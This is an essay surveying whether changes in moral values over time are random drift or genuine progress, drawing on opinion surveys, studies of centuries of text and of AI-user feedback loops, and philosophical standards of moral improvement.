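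Argument can still matter, because young people may be persuaded before their views settle, and small changes add up. If 1% of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 20 points in 40 years. Kiley and Vaisey's method may also miss some changes. The constant α would absorb any shift that affected everyone equally, and errors in the answers make opinions look more settled than they are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that short surveys have made people's values look too stable, because studies that follow people for longer have found changes in their values after major life events.

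### Trends without moral learning

Even if values have moved in a consistent direction, moral learning may not be the reason. Rising wealth could also explain the trend if, as Buchanan and Powell argue, inclusive morality is a luxury. Suppose tolerance depends only on income and rises by a fixed amount each time income doubles. In an economy where incomes grow by 2% a year, tolerance would rise by that amount about every 35 years. The trend would pass the reversal test and appear in many cultures, even though nobody had discovered anything about morality. A period of hardship would be a useful test, because people who had learned to be tolerant might be expected to stay tolerant when their incomes fell.

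Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values, and that values were more strongly linked to income than to geography, religion, inequality or political rights. But wealth doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. Over that period, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The share of people who considered responsibility an important quality in children fell slightly in Canada and more than doubled in Hong Kong.

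Contact between societies can also produce a shared trend. If ten countries change independently and at random, the chance that a given value rises in all ten is 1 in 1,024. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is 1 in 2. Randomly dividing the 94 societies into two groups doesn't solve this problem, because countries in one group trade with countries in the other and watch the same films. Jackson and Medvedev cite a study in which more educated people around the world held values closer to those of Americans, but they found no clear evidence that foreign entertainment makes people adopt foreign values. Copying can also be forced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that conquerors often impose their morality on the people they defeat.

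Kokotajlo suggested another possible cause. Moral beliefs may spread because they sound good, solve practical problems, make people happy or lead people to have more children. Beliefs that help people survive and raise families have an advantage in a poor farming village, while beliefs that sound good may spread more easily in a rich society. Moral opinion would then move steadily in one direction as societies grew richer. Kokotajlo said he had made this model up on the spot and that it was probably wrong in several ways, but it shows how a trend could be neither random nor a result of learning.

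The same doubt applies to the theory of argument advantage. In its model, opinion moves because some listeners ignore certain kinds of argument, whether or not those arguments are sound. If everyone accepted arguments about purity but only some people accepted arguments about fairness, opinion in the model would move towards purity. The surveys support the prediction that opinion moves towards positions backed by widely accepted arguments, but they can't show that those arguments are sound.

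### Predicting values from centuries of text

Opinion surveys cover only a few decades. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) tried to study a much longer period using books, laws, newspapers and other texts written between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained two language models on that century's texts to stand in for the people of the time. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions using about 5,100 questions.

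In one task, an AI system sees the preferences of each century in turn and tries to match the values of later centuries. The simplest method copies the most recent preferences, while others continue past trends. If values follow a random walk, the martingale condition implies that the best prediction for the next century is the present one, whereas continuing the trend should do better if values have a steady direction.

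The results depended on how the researchers trained the system. With direct preference optimisation, copying scored 31.7 at best, the highest score overall but only slightly above the 31.3 and 30.1 scored by the two ways of continuing trends. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, copying scored 23.3 at best, and continuing trends scored 27.2 and 29.5. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

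They support only tentative conclusions, because nine centuries give only eight steps, far fewer than the 96 in the earlier calculation. Almost all of the texts are also in English. The researchers built the historical models by further training a modern language model, which already reflected modern ideas, and they report that the models capture historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

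Qiu and colleagues also assume part of the answer in their scoring. They give more credit for resembling later centuries and call the result a measure of progress. They did this to avoid choosing a moral standard themselves, but if values had followed a random walk, each later century would still count as an advance. The texts don't all show a single direction. Religious themes, for example, peak in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and decline sharply after the 17th.

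### Feedback between AI systems and their users

A population can also settle on a value because it keeps hearing its own opinions repeated. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that language models may have this effect, since they learn from people's opinions and then influence those opinions.

In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes their own observations and listens to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source although its belief already contains theirs, so they count their own evidence again each time they consult it, like the mayor who treated three hearings of the same sermon as separate evidence.

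The outcome depends on the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, which measures how much old confidence returns to the group through the AI. If it is less than 1, the repeated evidence fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the repeated evidence grows faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, the product passes 1 once both weights exceed about 0.1. The group settled on a wrong answer in all 15 simulations with a product of 1.1.

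The researchers also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them discuss four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their own views. Their opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between people and ChatGPT models over about a year to measure how varied the users' moral, political and religious ideas were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model version changes that the researchers could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.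 They call the evidence preliminary because something else might have changed at the same time as the models.

A population caught in such a loop would pass several of the tests for a direction. Its opinions would converge, seldom reverse and be hard to change, as if they had reached one of Schwitzgebel's magnetic values. Researchers could detect the difference by comparing isolated communities. Groups that learned from good evidence should reach the same answer, while groups that mostly heard their own opinions repeated could settle on different ones. That comparison will be harder if people everywhere consult the same few AI systems.

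## What makes a change of values an improvement

A change of values can be steady and widespread and still be a change for the worse. Suppose that over two centuries one country after another came to accept forced labour, because the people who profited from it paid for the schools. Surveys would show support rising and seldom falling. The tests for a random walk would correctly show a direction, but calling the change a decline would also require a moral standard.

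### The judge's present values

The simplest standard is the current values of the person judging the change. The usual objection is that this is circular, since even random changes look like progress to people who judge them by the values they ended up with.

After Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged people to make decisions that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress, readers objected that acceptance of homosexuality looks like progress to us only because we accept it. Karnofsky replies in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* that he uses "progress" for changes the speaker considers improvements, not for whatever changes happen to come. The speaker might consider them improvements because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning. Karnofsky himself doesn't believe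 in objective moral truths. He compares morality to taste in art, which he thinks is subjective, but he still believes some art is great and would mildly like his own taste to become more highbrow.

In an online exchange about the essay, Karnofsky added that when he calls a change progress, he roughly means that he endorses it and wants more changes like it. This standard doesn't automatically favour the present, and he accepted that today's morality might be worse than that of the past in some ways, or even overall. A woman who is glad that slavery ended but regrets that people no longer take in strangers can call the first change progress and the second decline. But Karnofsky has little to offer someone who sees the acceptance of homosexuality as a random change. He says he and that person simply have a deep disagreement.

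Dale Jamieson starts from clear cases of moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery and the reduction of poverty, and requires any account of moral progress to include them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, he concedes that his choice of cases may reflect the liberal culture he lives in.

Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, points out that people also judge old physics and old technology by present standards, since they have no others. He adds that new values usually grow out of old ones. He imagines a society of chess players where the game suits only some people. Some players ask for a few rules from poker. The new rules suit more people, so the society adopts more of them, and its neighbours start to copy it. These people become poker players by learning from experience, rather than by suddenly looking down on chess for no reason.

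Comparing old and new values works best when people have lived under both and prefer the new ones for reasons they would have understood before the change. It works less well when the people who remember the old values have died. Being able to trace present values back to earlier ones is not enough to show improvement, because a village that grew a little more callous in every generation could do the same.

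Kokotajlo, in the same exchange as Karnofsky, agreed that a change is good if it leads to something morally better, but pointed out that an unreliable process can produce a good change. A society that adopts whichever beliefs sound good may come to accept gay people and later adopt something harmful for the same reason. He thought a person can usually trust her own future judgement, because she is more likely to have done some philosophy than to have fallen for propaganda. He saw no comparable reason to trust the future judgement of a whole society.

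Karnofsky answered that he wants to know what he would think after doing the kinds of things he expects to lead to progress, and that he had never proposed deferring to whatever he or anyone else will think. That brings his view close to Kokotajlo's, but someone still has to say what those things are, and Kokotajlo admitted that he wasn't sure which processes to trust.

### The verdict of the people affected

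Another possible test is whether the change was good for the people it affected. In 2019 Armstrong argued that the clearest improvements of recent centuries, such as the decline of slavery and racism, all involved better treatment of people whom societies used to treat badly. He suggested asking whether it would be better for a person not to be a slave if freedom would benefit him and not harm society. Armstrong thinks almost everyone in history would have said yes. Defenders of slavery therefore had to claim either that some people were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that the benefits to others made slavery worthwhile.

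Armstrong thinks the treatment of people has improved, while other values have changed without improving. People from the past might be horrified that we rarely see our second cousins and that we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. They might despise us for letting the courts defend our honour. Cultures also differ on the right balance between pride and humility, or between honesty and tact, and Armstrong sees no reason to believe the balance is improving. He expects the treatment of people to keep improving as knowledge and wealth increase, while values like honour and family loyalty drift further from our own.

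One commenter objected that freeing a slave always deprives somebody of the slave's labour. An owner in the valley could agree that the labourers gained from abolition and still oppose it because of what he lost.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. He argued that if there are no objective moral facts, slave owners who valued their own welfare above their slaves' held a terminal value, just as people who cared about their extended families did. Racism, which gives more weight to people of one's own race, would be a terminal value too. It is then unclear why losing one such value should count as progress and losing another as degeneration.

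Armstrong replied that people who value family ties usually think it good for other people's families to stick together too, and that he saw nothing similar with slavery. Dai quoted Southern politicians from the American Civil War era. One declared that Mississippi would rather see all its white people die on a single funeral pyre than live as the equals of black people. Another reminded white men who owned no slaves that slavery gave even the poorest of them a kind of nobility. These men valued a way of life that included slavery, not only its profits. Armstrong accepted that racism can be a terminal value, and that slave owners might have come to hold it after first using it to justify something profitable.

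His two classes of change still differ after this concession. Enslaved people gained enormously from abolition, while no comparable group has gained from a shift between honesty and tact. But calling abolition progress for this reason assumes that the slaves' gain mattered more than their owners' attachment to rank, which a committed racist would deny. The people affected can also misjudge their own position. For example, a labourer whose parents taught him that he was born to serve may not object to serving.

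### Solving problems without a final goal

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks people can make moral progress without a final goal in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes "progress from" a bad state from "progress to" a fixed goal. Similarly, doctors can cure one disease after another without knowing what perfect health would be.

Kitcher believes that morality began as a way to deal with "altruism failures", in which members of a group ignored one another's interests. Early humans lived in small bands under harsh conditions, and such failures led to conflicts that could endanger the group. People who didn't feel altruistic could still act as altruists would by following a rule to give weight to another person's wishes. Societies have since refined their rules to deal with new problems, and Kitcher thinks this work has no end point.

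A situation counts as a problem, at first sight, if some person or group resents it. The labourers in the valley resented forced labour, but the owners might equally resent its abolition. On Kitcher's test, a solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in a conversation where they all knew the facts and sympathised with one another. In such a conversation, the owners would understand what the labourers suffered and care about it, so they would find it much harder to defend forced labour.

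Sauer doubts that solving problems is the same as making moral progress. Sterilising every teenager would end teenage pregnancy, but few people would call it progress. He takes the example from a discussion of work by the philosopher Amanda Roth, whose account resembles Kitcher's. She replies that a real solution must not create worse problems than it removes, and that people's background values help determine what counts as a solution.

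Sauer also mentions an ancient rule that allowed a man whose daughter had been raped to rape the rapist's daughter. Later law punished only the rapist. This was clearly an improvement, but Sauer can't see what problem it solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. Kitcher could answer that the rapist's daughter surely resented the old rule, and that no conversation that included her would end in support for it.

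That answer depends on including her in the conversation and requiring the men to sympathise with her. These are moral requirements, and a man who thinks women's wishes don't matter could reject them. Without such requirements, a society might solve its conflicts unjustly. The philosopher Catherine Wilson similarly observes that assigning people to rigid social roles may hold a society together very well.

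### The reliability of the process

Kokotajlo's distinction suggests judging a change by the process that produced it. Suppose half of all proposed changes to a society's values are good. If the society decides by open argument that includes the people affected, it adopts 90% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones, so about 82% of the changes it adopts are good. If it adopts whatever sounds noble, it adopts 90% of the good proposals and 80% of the bad ones, and only about 53% of the changes it adopts are good.

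Both methods adopt good proposals equally often, so a historian who studied only the good proposals would see no difference between them. But a change that comes from open argument has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82% chance of being good, while one adopted because it sounded noble has only a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) ≈ 53% chance. Knowing which method produced a change is therefore useful when nobody can yet tell whether the change is good.

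The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power often fail to see moral problems, and that a better argument is rarely enough to correct them. Drawing on British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement, she concludes that protest and other forms of political conflict can unsettle accepted norms and make a society reflect on its practices instead of rationalising them.

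Nobody can measure how often a process goes wrong without already knowing which changes were good. One could reply that people face the same difficulty with thermometers, which they check in ice and boiling water and then trust where they don't know the temperature. They could likewise check a moral process against cases that almost everyone agrees on, such as slavery, and then rely on it in disputed cases.

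A process that worked in the past may stop working. Kokotajlo worries about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a useful measure to become misleading once people aim at it too hard. For example, beliefs that sounded kind may usually have been kind when few people were competing to sound kind, but this may change as more people compete. We can spot some faults in a process without settling any moral question. If a campaign relied on forged evidence or silenced the people it concerned, its success is poor evidence that its conclusion was right, even for someone who agrees with it.

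### Moral truth and convergence

Moral realists have a more direct standard, on which values improve when they come closer to the objective moral truth. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history gives evidence that such a truth exists and that people have been approaching it. He believes societies are converging on liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence.

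Huemer's evidence covers many issues. Slavery was once common and is now illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Alexander and Peter earned the title "the Great" through wars of conquest for which people today would probably consider them criminals. Huemer thinks these changes can't be a random walk because they fit a single outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have affected nearly every society.

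He also rejects the main alternative explanations. Biological evolution is too slow to explain the change, since American segregation laws ended only in the 1960s and no gene for racism disappeared at that time. Industrialization might have made slavery less profitable, but that doesn't explain why people also turned against torture and gave women the vote.

Huemer's own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, much as they grasp mathematical truths, although emotion and culture often mislead them. In every period a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours. John Locke, for example, saw that it was wrong to persecute people for their religion, but still refused to tolerate atheists. Such reformers tend to be intelligent and influential, so they can improve their society's values slightly, and the next reformers start from there. On this account, the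 injustice of slavery helps to explain its abolition without acting as a physical cause. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then we should expect slavery to have ended.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the trends are connected. Slavery was often a racist practice, so opposition to either slavery or racism encouraged opposition to the other. The movements for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. Countries also influenced one another and negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after a war that had affected many of them. Hopster adds that people questioned the morality of slavery long before the campaign against it succeeded, and that the campaign succeeded because wage labour had since become a workable alternative.

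He also gives reasoning a role, because people who want to be consistent feel pressure to treat similar cases alike. Huemer objects that no one can learn from logic that strangers and neighbours are similar in the way that matters, so reformers must have seen this by moral intuition. Hopster agrees that this similarity is a moral premise, but he thinks that social conditions and lessons from history can explain why people came to accept it.

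*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) puts more weight on self-interest. Most people dislike being at the mercy of the powerful and resist when they can. Cofnas cites evidence that hunter-gatherers overthrew domineering leaders and lived roughly as equals until farming brought hierarchy back, so modern liberalism is partly a return to an older arrangement. People also empathise more easily as societies become safer and richer. Neither cause requires anyone to have discovered a moral truth.

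If Cofnas is right, convergence is not evidence for realism, although he accepts that it is not evidence against realism either. Suppose someone gives realism a 50% chance. If she thinks convergence was 80% likely if realism is true and 20% likely if it is false, learning of the convergence should raise her credence to 80%. If she thinks convergence was 80% likely either way, her credence should stay at 50%.

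Other critics doubt that there has been much convergence to explain. *Testing Moral Progress* argues that history shows "change, not convergence", and that rising wealth explains the changes better than the gradual discovery of moral truth does. In the surveys since 1981, countries also moved apart on most values. Sauer holds that cultures have always shared their most basic values, so they had no need to converge on them. He also asks why liberal values spread so recently if reason was responsible, since people have long been able to reason.

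A realist could accept many of these causes and say that the complaints of oppressed people drew attention to real injustices. But as *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues, she would then need separate evidence that people had converged for the right reasons. She also can't compare a new value directly with the moral truth, so like everyone else, she has to judge whether a change has brought people closer to it by looking at the arguments for the change, its effects on people and how it came about.

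### The acceptance of homosexuality

By Karnofsky's standard, the acceptance of homosexuality is progress for anyone who endorses it and wants more changes like it. Someone who condemns homosexuality can use the same standard to call it a decline.

Gay people gained a great deal, including freedom from prison and the need for secrecy. Other people lost much less. A man who wanted everyone to live by the rules of his religion may mind the change, but it doesn't put him in prison. Some defenders of the old laws might have claimed that punishing gay people was good for them because it saved their souls. In Armstrong's terms, they would have been defending bad treatment with a factual claim about who benefited.

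Kitcher's account leads to a similar conclusion. Gay people resented the old laws, and it is hard to imagine them endorsing those laws in a conversation where everyone knew the facts and sympathised with everyone else.

It is less clear how reliable the process that changed attitudes toward gay people was. Sauer, drawing on work by Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, points out that gay people are spread almost randomly through society. Once coming out became less risky, nearly everyone learned that a friend or relative they already liked was gay. Racial prejudice is harder to reduce this way, because race is visible and people of different races often live apart. Getting to know gay people is a fairly good way to learn about them, since people could check what they had heard against the gay people they knew. If the worst stories had been true, this contact should have confirmed them.

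But people also change their values to conform. A commenter in the exchange with Karnofsky imagined waking from a simulation and learning that nobody in the real world accepted homosexuality. He doubted that his own acceptance would last long. If many people are like him, their present view of homosexuality depends partly on what their neighbours happen to think.

Realists can appeal to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks that the reasons against suppressing homosexuality existed long before people recognised them. He contrasts them with the reasons for freedom of religion, which he thinks people could not have grasped before modern ideas about the state and the individual developed. Huemer sees greater tolerance as part of the movement towards liberalism, although he notes that the ancient Greeks were more likely to accept homosexuality than many religious communities are today.

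All five standards can support the central change, that many societies stopped punishing gay people. But they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because most of these verdicts depend on the assumption that gay people's interests count as much as anyone else's. The standards may give conflicting verdicts on other changes made in the name of acceptance. The same commenter imagined a ban on Dante's *Divine Comedy* because it sends gay people to Hell, and said he wouldn't consider that progress. Some people would endorse the ban and some gay readers might welcome it, but other readers, gay and straight, would lose a great poem. A society that adopted whatever sounded noble might approve the ban without much thought.

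### Approving a change in one's own values

Suppose one of the owners in the valley has a fixed utility function that gives each labourer's welfare a fifth of the weight of his own and ignores the other owner. Forced labour raises his welfare by 3 and lowers that of each of the three labourers by 4, so he values it at 3 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.6. A pill would make him give each labourer's welfare the same weight as his own. He would then value forced labour at 3 − 12 = −9 and would free the labourers. By his present values, freeing them would be worse by 0.6, so he refuses the pill, as Rebecca refused hers.

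An agent can always use its present values to judge a change in itself. The circularity isn't a problem for the agent, because it is only trying to get what it values, not to prove that those values are good. But it can't approve a change on the grounds that the new values weigh things more accurately than its present ones.

The labourers would all want him to take the pill, but their wishes matter to him only as much as his utility function weights them. If he also assigned a utility of 1 to having motives that the people around him could accept, he would take the pill, since 1 is more than 0.6.

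He can use Kitcher's standard only where new facts reveal a problem, for example that the labourers suffer more than he thought.

A value learner can make more use of reliability. Suppose it would gain 1 by adopting a good change and lose 2 by adopting a bad one. It should then adopt a change only if the change has more than a two-thirds chance of being good. It would accept changes that came from open argument, which have an 82% chance of being good, and reject those that a society had adopted because they sounded noble, which have a 53% chance. This works only if its fixed rule for weighing evidence gets these probabilities right.

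An agent can use moral truth as a standard only if its values refer to it. Dai feared that people might build an AI on the assumption that there is no moral truth, and that it would preserve a terminal value, such as racism, that was in fact wrong. Armstrong suggested that a person could say in advance what would convince her that moral realism was true, and include among her preferences one for following the moral truth if it was. His method for synthesising her preferences would normally give this one a large weight but not let it override all the others, because most people don't feel that strongly about it. To make it decisive, she would have to build it into the method from the start.

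Armstrong was puzzled by the idea of a moral truth that failed to convince everyone who understood it. The owner in the valley shows how that could happen. If his utility function has no preference for following the moral truth, he could learn that equal weights were objectively correct, believe it, and still refuse the pill.
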